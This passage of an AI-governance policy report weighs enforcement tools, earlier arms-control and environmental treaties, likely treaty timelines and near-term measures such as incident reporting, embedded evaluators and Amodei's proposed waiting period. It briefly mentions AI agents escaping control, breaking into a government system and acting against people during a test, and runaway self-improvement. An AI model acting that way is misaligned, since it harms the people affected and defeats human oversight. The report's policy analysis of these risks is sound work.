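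Chip controls more directly limit a country's ability to cheat. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can all use them, but the controls affect only future purchases and, over time, encourage the targeted country to build its own chip industry. The United States also already restricts sales to China, and a penalty that applies whether or not China complies gives it no reason to comply. To use chip controls for enforcement, the United States would first have to sell China more chips and then be ready to stop, but the additional chips would increase what China could do if the agreement failed.

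Disrupting a data centre, by sabotage or bombing, is the fastest tool and the most dangerous. The MIRI draft allows it as a last resort, and Plan A depends on the threat of it. Only a few states, chiefly the United States and China, could hope to sabotage a well-defended data centre through a cyberattack. More states could bomb one, but the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Members of an agreement could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined.

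The risk of attacking a site to stop a forbidden training run depends mostly on the target. The United States or China could destroy a site in a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, but the attack would kill people and set a precedent that others might use against them. An attack by one of them on the other could start a nuclear war. A cyberattack is less likely to escalate, since it may kill nobody and the attacker can deny it. In either kind of attack, the attacker may misread intelligence and mistake ordinary work for a forbidden training run, and would have to act before the developers finished and copied the model.

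## What happened to earlier ambitious treaties?

Governments have agreed before to cap, ban and inspect dangerous technologies, and some of those agreements worked well. But most of the ambitious ones took six to seventeen years to come into force, and their inspectors could do little once a powerful government, or one with a powerful ally, stopped cooperating.

### What the statistics show

The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work is a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to estimate a treaty's effects. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. The team analysed 53 treaties.

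Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that outside trade and finance, a new treaty is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it has enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

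For AI, this evidence is discouraging for the middle of the ladder, where governments would mostly warn one another and test models together. It is more encouraging for agreements with penalties, but governments have so far refused to make them. Oversight is probably still necessary, because nobody can punish a violation they haven't noticed.

The review is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

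$$Z = \frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error of the estimate}}$$

A Z above about 2 means that chance is unlikely to explain the effect, but the effect may still be small. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war would have an enormous effect but might have a low Z, because such wars are too rare for statistics to detect the difference. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may show no measurable effect because they haven't been studied rigorously.

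The team also left out treaties between only two countries, so the review contains none of the American–Soviet arms agreements that a US–China deal would most resemble. It did find that treaties among smaller groups do better. Poirier places the advantage below about five countries, possibly because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

Another problem is that governments choose which treaties to join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu explains similar findings about human rights treaties differently. He argues that the states that sign differ from those that don't, so the treaty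 may not have caused the abuse. A treaty can also look more effective than it is if only states that already meant to comply have joined. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract states that are willing to comply and constrain them afterwards.

The best counter-evidence on a security treaty is a 2016 study by Lupu and Matthew Fuhrmann, which predates the review. They studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports their finding that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing the bomb in any year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed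 constant, about half of non-members would pursue the bomb within ten years, compared with 11% of members.

Governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide their intentions, so the comparison may still fail to account for them. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Of the 13 statistical studies they list, six link the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven report mixed results or no significant link.

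The result fits the 2022 review, because the NPT has inspectors and a route to United Nations sanctions. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. But India and Pakistan, which badly wanted the bomb, never joined.

### Two nuclear plans that fell short

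The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for reserving the largest training runs for an international laboratory. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. No country would be able to veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

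Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, to accept inspections while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. China could object for the same reason to an AI freeze that began while the United States was ahead. Unlike Baruch's plan, the MIRI draft would at least give both countries a veto.

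The nuclear test-ban talks also failed, but came closer to agreement. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954. By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle on a complete ban, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

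Both numbers were political judgments, as Daley points out, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The negotiators also disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work. That August the two countries signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which countries could detect from outside. The treaty didn't cover underground tests. It came into force in October, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

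The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though it did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. AI negotiators could easily reach a similarly partial agreement that limits the huge training runs outsiders can detect and leaves smaller ones alone, though even that would be worth something.

A complete test ban followed in 1996 but has never come into force, because several countries whose ratification it needs have refused. Still, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since its adoption. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study based on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, reports that practitioners broadly agree the treaty and its worldwide network of sensors essentially halted testing. The United States helps pay for the network but has not ratified the treaty.

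### Bans with and without inspectors

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975, which is fast for a worldwide ban. The negotiators saved time by leaving out inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a large weapons programme. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the convention did nothing to detect the programme, and defectors eventually exposed it. One of the most important, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect companies' secrets, and according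 to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, consensus on any new duties is likely to be difficult today. Bennett credits the convention with creating a strong norm, because no state is publicly known to have used biological weapons since. A norm against use would offer little protection with AI, though, because secretly building superintelligence could be dangerous even if the country never deliberately used it.

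The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created a full inspectorate, took much longer. Countries had banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but could still make and store it. Talks on a complete ban began in 1980, countries signed it in 1993, and it came into force in 1997. Ratification took twice as long as widely expected. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit private chemical plants, under elaborate rules to protect trade secrets. By 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

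According to Bennett, the chemical weapons ban faced nearly every obstacle that usually prevents a treaty. Many countries had the weapons, the ingredients had civilian uses, and the inspections were extensive. Interviewees called the treaty's existence "nothing short of a miracle". Bennett says it succeeded because powerful countries pushed for it together, the talks ended during the thaw after the Cold War, and people already found the weapons abhorrent. The weapons also had limited military value, because they can contaminate the battlefield for the army that uses them.

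That last reason is a bad sign for AI treaties. Bennett finds that successful treaties generally limit weapons that are less useful than the alternatives, and that no country would accept a restriction it thought would endanger its security. Governments, however, consider frontier AI highly useful.

### Warships and spray cans

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best example of rivals giving up something they valued. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the largest navies scrap many of their battleships. Five countries signed a treaty twelve weeks later, and it came into force in August 1923. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that an agreement became possible because incentives had changed, as Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Battleships were also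 easy to count, and few shipyards could build them.

The Washington Naval Treaty had two weaknesses that matter for AI. It capped total tonnage only for battleships and aircraft carriers, so the navies competed to build cruisers just under the treaty's size limit for individual ships. If governments capped compute, companies might similarly compete harder on training methods. The treaty also allowed Japan only three-fifths as much tonnage as the United States or Britain. Japan accepted this in 1922, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended in 1936. China might likewise sign an agreement that gave it a smaller share of computing power, then later withdraw.

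Most experts consider the Montreal Protocol the most successful environmental treaty. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Nordic governments proposed international controls in 1983, and two years later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that the agreement began with 24 countries in 1987. It came into force in 1989, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by about 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

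Members of the Montreal Protocol first promised to halve their use of the main CFCs, then agreed to a full phase-out once substitutes looked practical. DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. Another reason for the protocol's success, according to Barrett et al. (2024), is that its duties were binding and members could enforce them through trade. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made joining the easier choice. Even the easiest version of an AI cap lacks a leading company that, like DuPont, would make money from the substitute.

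Researchers distinguish "benign" problems, where countries want much the same thing, from "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which would explain why the Community met its targets quickly. Limiting AI is much closer to the malign end for the United States and China, at least while each sees a lead in AI as valuable.

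### How inspectors fared in Iran, Syria and Russia

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. European governments began talks in 2003. After years of United Nations sanctions, Iran and six powers reached a deal in July 2015, which took effect in January 2016. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

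The Iran nuclear deal worked until 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept complying for a time, then gradually stopped. The deal was a political commitment, so Trump could leave without anyone's permission. Leicht still considers it far more effective than many other efforts against nuclear proliferation, partly because it targeted one risk from one country and had the support of China and Russia.

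Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has refused to let the IAEA back into them since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they left the agency unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

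Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but bombing began before the inspection could take place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October, at the Security Council, the agency's head asked Iran for immediate access.

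The MIRI draft and Plan A both rely on the threat of force, but a country will probably expel inspectors if its data centre is bombed. The attacker would have destroyed the chips it knew about, but it could no longer use inspections to find other chips or copies of the model.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country. Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and it kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 other members suspended its voting rights. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that stronger penalties failed because Russia, which backed Syria, could block them in the Security Council.

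The inspectors made progress only after rebels overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. The organisation restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Getting that far had taken thirteen years, even though Syria is a small and weak country.

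Russia itself has faced even less. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil noted in November 2024 that the inspectorate had opened no official investigation. Russia also stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022, and six months later it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could properly check whether the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

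Inspections have a good technical record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had significant ones. That record may be incomplete, because some of Bennett's interviewees knew of countries that consistently broke a treaty despite its inspections, while others chose not to confront them. Still, the main failures in Iran, Syria and Russia came from governments that refused access or shielded violators. The United States and China would both be powerful enough to do the same under an AI agreement.

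### How long an AI treaty might take

The middle column of the table gives the year an AI treaty would come into force if serious talks started in 2027 and it took as long as each earlier agreement did, counting from the first formal proposal or talks. The table includes START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, because inspectors from each side continuously monitored some of the other's sites.

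The right-hand column has dates from two forecasts. The *AI 2040* scenario assumes that governments deliberately slow AI down. The other forecast is a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task.

| Year | Treaty that took as long | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | | 10% chance of outperforming people (survey) |
| 2029 | Washington Naval Treaty (1921–1923) | United States and China reach Plan A (*AI 2040*) |
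| 2033 | Montreal Protocol (1983–1989) | |
| 2034 | Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1975) | |
| 2035 | | AI matches the best experts at nearly every task (*AI 2040*) |
| 2036 | Partial test ban (1954–1963) | |
| 2039 | START I (1982–1994) | |
| 2040 | Iran deal (2003–2016) | Superintelligence (*AI 2040*) |
| 2044 | Chemical Weapons Convention (1980–1997) | |
| 2047 | | 50% chance of outperforming people (survey) |

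Only the naval treaty was fast enough to match Plan A. The median agreement took nine years. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect in 2036, after AI had matched the best experts even in a scenario with a slowdown. Counting from 2023, when campaigners first proposed a worldwide compute cap, it would take effect in 2032. The survey's later date deserves little weight because the survey is old and AI has advanced very quickly since.

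Treaties take less time to write than these totals suggest. British, American and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks in Moscow, and formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took nine months. Most of the other years passed before governments wanted an agreement. Bennett describes successful treaties as drawing on decades of preparation that somebody could use when the politics changed. An AI treaty could therefore move quickly if the United States and China became willing and the tools for checking compliance already existed. Designing inspections during the talks can add a lot of time, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty.

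Coming into force may also be the wrong measure of a treaty's success. The 2022 review found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than when they measured them later. Poirier and Hoffman think this suggests that negotiating changes how governments behave. It could equally mean that the effects fade over time. Either way, two governments that had agreed on a text could start to follow it at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some arms limits they never ratified.

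### Which helpful conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Battleships, CFCs | Yes for chips; less and less for models |
| Good substitutes | CFCs | For some uses only |
| Visible harm | Poison gas, ozone hole | Incidents, but no disaster |
| Rough parity | Nuclear missiles | Close in models, far apart in computing power |
| Civil and military uses easy to separate | Battleships, missiles | No |
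| Low military value | Chemical and biological weapons | No |

The small number of chipmakers is the condition that most favours an AI treaty. Countries outside the treaty would struggle to get advanced chips, so members could use trade to bring them in, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that arms control is harder to sustain when more countries can get the technology and one defection tempts others to follow.

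Some users have substitutes for more capable general models. A hospital may need only a narrow system that reads scans, and most businesses could keep using existing models. But a company that wants to sell a more capable general model has no substitute for it, and neither does an army that fears its enemies will have one. Governments could pay companies to stop developing these models, though nobody has offered the industry anything close to the money it hopes to make.

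Bennett found that the vast majority of successful arms treaties followed a disaster or an urgent threat of one, which is partly why Leicht expects AI agreements to be reactive too. AI agents have already broken into a government system and acted against real people during a test. These incidents alarmed specialists and some governments, but they did far less harm than the gas attacks of the First World War.

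Parity is harder to judge, because the American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. Daley points out that some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other, and that an AI race may offer no such basis if the winner could keep its lead permanently. The naval treaty suggests that rivals can also agree on unequal limits for a while. But the weaker side has to find the inequality tolerable, and the stronger side has to stop hoping for a larger advantage.

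AI does worst on the separation of civil and military uses. Bennett thinks difficulty separating them may be the factor most closely linked to failure, following Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections of such technology reveal too much. The one exception on record is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. AI negotiators who followed that precedent could probably reach an agreement more quickly, but they would have to trust the other side's word.

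### The treaties that nobody attempted

All of this evidence comes from proposals that got far enough to leave a record. Bennett wanted to study arms-control initiatives that had failed completely, but was unable to. Interviewees agreed that there must be many but could not identify them precisely. The best example Bennett could give was a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, which diplomats have discussed for decades without agreeing on a text.

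Leaving out failed proposals makes treaties look faster than they are. Suppose four of ten proposals succeed, half of them within nine years. The typical successful treaty then takes nine years, but a new proposal has only a 20% chance of being in force by then. The table has the same flaw because it leaves out the Baruch Plan and the complete test ban, neither of which has come into force.

Selection can also hide a treaty's success. Countries that never ratified the comprehensive nuclear test ban have mostly stopped testing anyway, so researchers who compared members with non-members would find little difference and might conclude that the ban had failed. Governments rarely negotiate over easy problems, and if they save treaties for the hardest ones, a poor average record reflects the difficulty of those problems more than the limits of treaties.

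## Which narrower measures could be in force within two years?

Governments could have several useful AI rules in force by the end of 2028 without a treaty. The most likely ones would require companies to report serious incidents and let outsiders examine their models. Most of the leading developers are American, so the outcome depends mainly on Congress and President Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029. Britain is trying to get agreement through the G20.

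### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. He first described the plan in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails, which amount to the following:

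1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails could become enforceable rules fairly easily, because an official can check whether a company reported an incident by a deadline or gave an evaluator the access it promised. Prompt reports would help governments contain cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control, and independent checks might catch a dangerous model before its release. The fourth guardrail is more an aim than a duty, and nobody can yet verify the first because developers don't know how to make a model reliably do what they intend.

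G20 leaders can issue declarations but cannot make law, so each government has to act under its own powers. The leaders usually meet near the end of the year, so even a successful summit in 2027 would leave parliaments only about a year to write the duties into law by the end of 2028.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. Recent G20 meetings are not encouraging. In September, under the American presidency, G20 ministers agreed on *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which promotes productivity and economic growth. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, from the South African think tank SAIIA, notes that the United States boycotted the 2025 summit and that China sent a representative below the level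 of head of government. The other members adopted a declaration anyway. Britain could also proceed without the United States in 2027, but the resulting compact would not cover most of the companies it was written for.

China seems easier to persuade to sign than the United States, since Xi's calls for human control of AI are close to Burnham's first guardrail. The United States might still sign something vague. Britain's harder decision would be how much of the second and third guardrails to give up for a US signature.

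Britain could also act alone by passing a law that requires any company selling a frontier model there to report incidents and give the AI Security Institute access. Ministers have chosen to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order seems wrong because a British law would give other governments a tested text to copy, while waiting for the G20 lets Washington delay British rules as well as international ones. The risk is that companies would release their models late in Britain or not at all. Diplomacy may not be the only reason for the delay, since Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to address.

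In February, Chatham House (2026) argued that large AI summits are too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement, and that people should develop solutions in smaller groups and use the summits to expand them. Britain could follow this advice by agreeing with a few allies on the definition of a serious incident before the G20 summit. It also doesn't need anyone's permission to offer the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which is another part of Burnham's plan.

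### Amodei's plan for American law

On 30 November, the day Burnham set out his guardrails, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a halt, and only the first has much to do with whether governments could achieve one.

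Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what Amodei wants:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
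- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Much of this would make existing practice compulsory, since leading companies already publish safety frameworks, submit models for testing and admit evaluators.

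The power to block a model has a precedent too. On 12 June, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. But the order controlled who could use a finished model, and the same powers probably could not stop a company from training one. Officials also had no published standard to apply. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which would protect companies from arbitrary orders and make a block more likely to survive in court.

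The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Suppose a company takes *g* days to develop each new model, then has to wait *w* days before that model can help with the next. If the company made no progress at all while it waited, its pace would fall to:

$$\frac{g}{g+w}$$

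| Days to develop each model | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |

These are upper limits, because researchers would keep using the older model in the meantime. The rule would change little while each model takes half a year to produce, but it would have a large effect if AI systems began to produce their successors in a month. This suits a rule meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, since companies would bear most of the burden only if that danger arrived.

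Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment. A leading company can evidently manage voluntary delays of this length.

Unless Congress defined "significantly greater capabilities" carefully, a company could easily evade the rule by making many small upgrades, each too minor to trigger a wait. Only evaluators embedded in the company could check which models were doing research. Chinese developers would be free to ignore the rule. If they are about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, two full 90-day waits could, in the worst case, erase the United States' lead.

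Amodei proposes combining the rules with stricter export controls, a ban on Chinese access to overseas data centres and better protection of companies' secrets. These additions make the plan easier to defend in Washington but harder to extend to China later, because Beijing wants the export controls relaxed.

His last principle, an industry-wide limit on the pace of progress, is the least developed. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen quote Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". Regulators could not enforce either idea without an agreed measure of general capability. Taken literally, OpenAI's demand for proof would also mean a halt for now.

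### "Regulatory capture"

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to benefit itself.

The charge has some force, because Anthropic already does part of what Amodei wants the law to require. Its rivals would have more to change, and a new company would find the frontier harder to reach. Congress should also be careful about what companies ask for in exchange. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed framework for describing in detail how federal law should override state laws, but saying far less about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress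 enacted such a framework as written, companies could escape state rules immediately while the federal checks were still years away.

A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be sound, and Congress can write the law to reduce the conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Congress could go further and keep state laws in place until the federal tests are running.

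Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU will begin applying strict liability rules on 9 December, so this is one of the quickest measures available. Liability suits harms that a court can trace to a product and a company can afford to pay for. If someone started a pandemic with AI's help, a court might not be able to trace it to a product, and the company might not be able to afford the damages. Sacks may not find this worrying, since he thinks the alarm about AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

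### Could Congress pass a law in time?

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their Senate leadership has said that AI will be a top priority. To enact a law, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). Stanton quotes two professors who disagree about whether that is likely. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

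On 23 July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, only seven weeks after publication of the 269-page draft it was based on, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill covers risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. An agency would then have to write those standards. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would probably face arguments about which models and companies to cover, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that such details have often held up legislation.

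Laws also take time to come into force. California's legislation, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. The EU took two years to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. At the EU's pace, Congress would have to pass a testing law this month for officials to enforce it by the end of 2028. Reporting duties could start by then even if Congress didn't pass them until the middle of 2028.

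A measure is most likely to avoid a veto if it starts from something Trump already supports. On 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves", so a law that only copied it might achieve little. The law would achieve more if it required the auditors to report to a government agency.

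### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

Developing these tools is preparation, so it needs much less political agreement than a limit. Government research agencies could fund the work under their existing powers if Congress gave them the money, and teams of mock attackers could test whether the tools worked. The tools would not make anyone safer until governments used them. If work on secure monitoring processors started in 2027, Scher and Thiergart's estimate implies that they would be ready between 2029 and 2032, and a later start would push those dates back.

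In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe, without waiting for the federal government. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that month that Altman and Amodei agreed on the need to slow down, but that slowing down would be harder than agreeing to it. One obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The US government could help by stating which safety agreements it would allow.

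### Rating nine measures

These rough ratings again cover the period to the end of 2028. Benefit means how much a measure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe if it worked as intended.

| Measure | Technical | Political | Administrative | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles (G20) | High: a text needs no new tools | Medium: Washington may accept only vague wording | High: diplomats can draft it | Low: nobody could enforce it |
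| Incident warnings (US and China) | High: needs a secure channel and a definition | High: both leaders have agreed to a channel | Medium: nobody has named the staff | Low: stops no model, but may prevent a misunderstanding |
| Incident reporting law (US) | High: companies already investigate incidents | Medium: bipartisan interest, possible veto | High: a small office could run it | Medium: victims and regulators learn sooner |
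| Strict product liability (US) | Medium: courts must trace harm to a model | Medium: Sacks favours liability, but companies may resist strict rules | High: courts already exist | Low: a company could not pay for a catastrophe |
| Funding for verification tools (US) | High: prototypes exist | Medium: limits nobody, but costs money | High: agencies already fund research | Low alone; high if an agreement follows |
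| Embedded evaluators (US law) | High: METR already does this | Medium: Trump's accord supports similar steps | Medium: skilled people are scarce, but dozens would do | Medium: they see unreleased models and research plans |
| Tests with a power to block (US law) | Medium: tests find faults but cannot prove safety | Low: Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing | Low: the testing centre is too small | High: could stop a model with a known danger |
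| Wait of 60 to 90 days (US law) | Medium: "much stronger" needs a definition | Low: slows only American companies | Medium: needs evaluators inside each company | Medium: works best when progress is fastest |
| Compute cap (US and China) | Medium for huge runs, low for small ones | Low: neither government has offered one | Low: no inspectors or inspection law | High: limits the most capable models directly |

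The easiest measures have the least effect. Governments are willing to sign principles or open a warning channel largely because they can do so without changing what any company builds. Every measure that could stop a dangerous model has at least one low rating.

Incident reporting is easy and could still matter. Anthropic's proposed framework would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. With such a rule, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach within weeks instead of months. The EU already requires incident reporting, though the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that the scope of this requirement depends on how broadly officials and courts read the law.

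A British bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It doesn't yet cover government services, even though Burnham said in November that AI appeared to have helped someone attack the work and pensions ministry. So far the government has promised only to review that gap.

Reports also affect what governments will agree to later. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, examine how a crisis could lead countries to coordinate on AI. A near miss can persuade a government only if the government hears about it, and companies have an obvious reason not to report it.

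Embedded evaluators probably offer the most benefit for their cost of any measure in the table. They are cheap, need no agreement with China, and would make two harder measures easier to adopt, because regulators cannot impose a waiting period on an internal model, or block it, if they don't know it exists. However, evaluators cannot stop a model themselves. If they found a dangerous one in 2027 and the company refused to act, stopping it would depend on whether the president was willing to improvise another order like the one in June.

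## Is it useful to recommend what governments cannot yet do?

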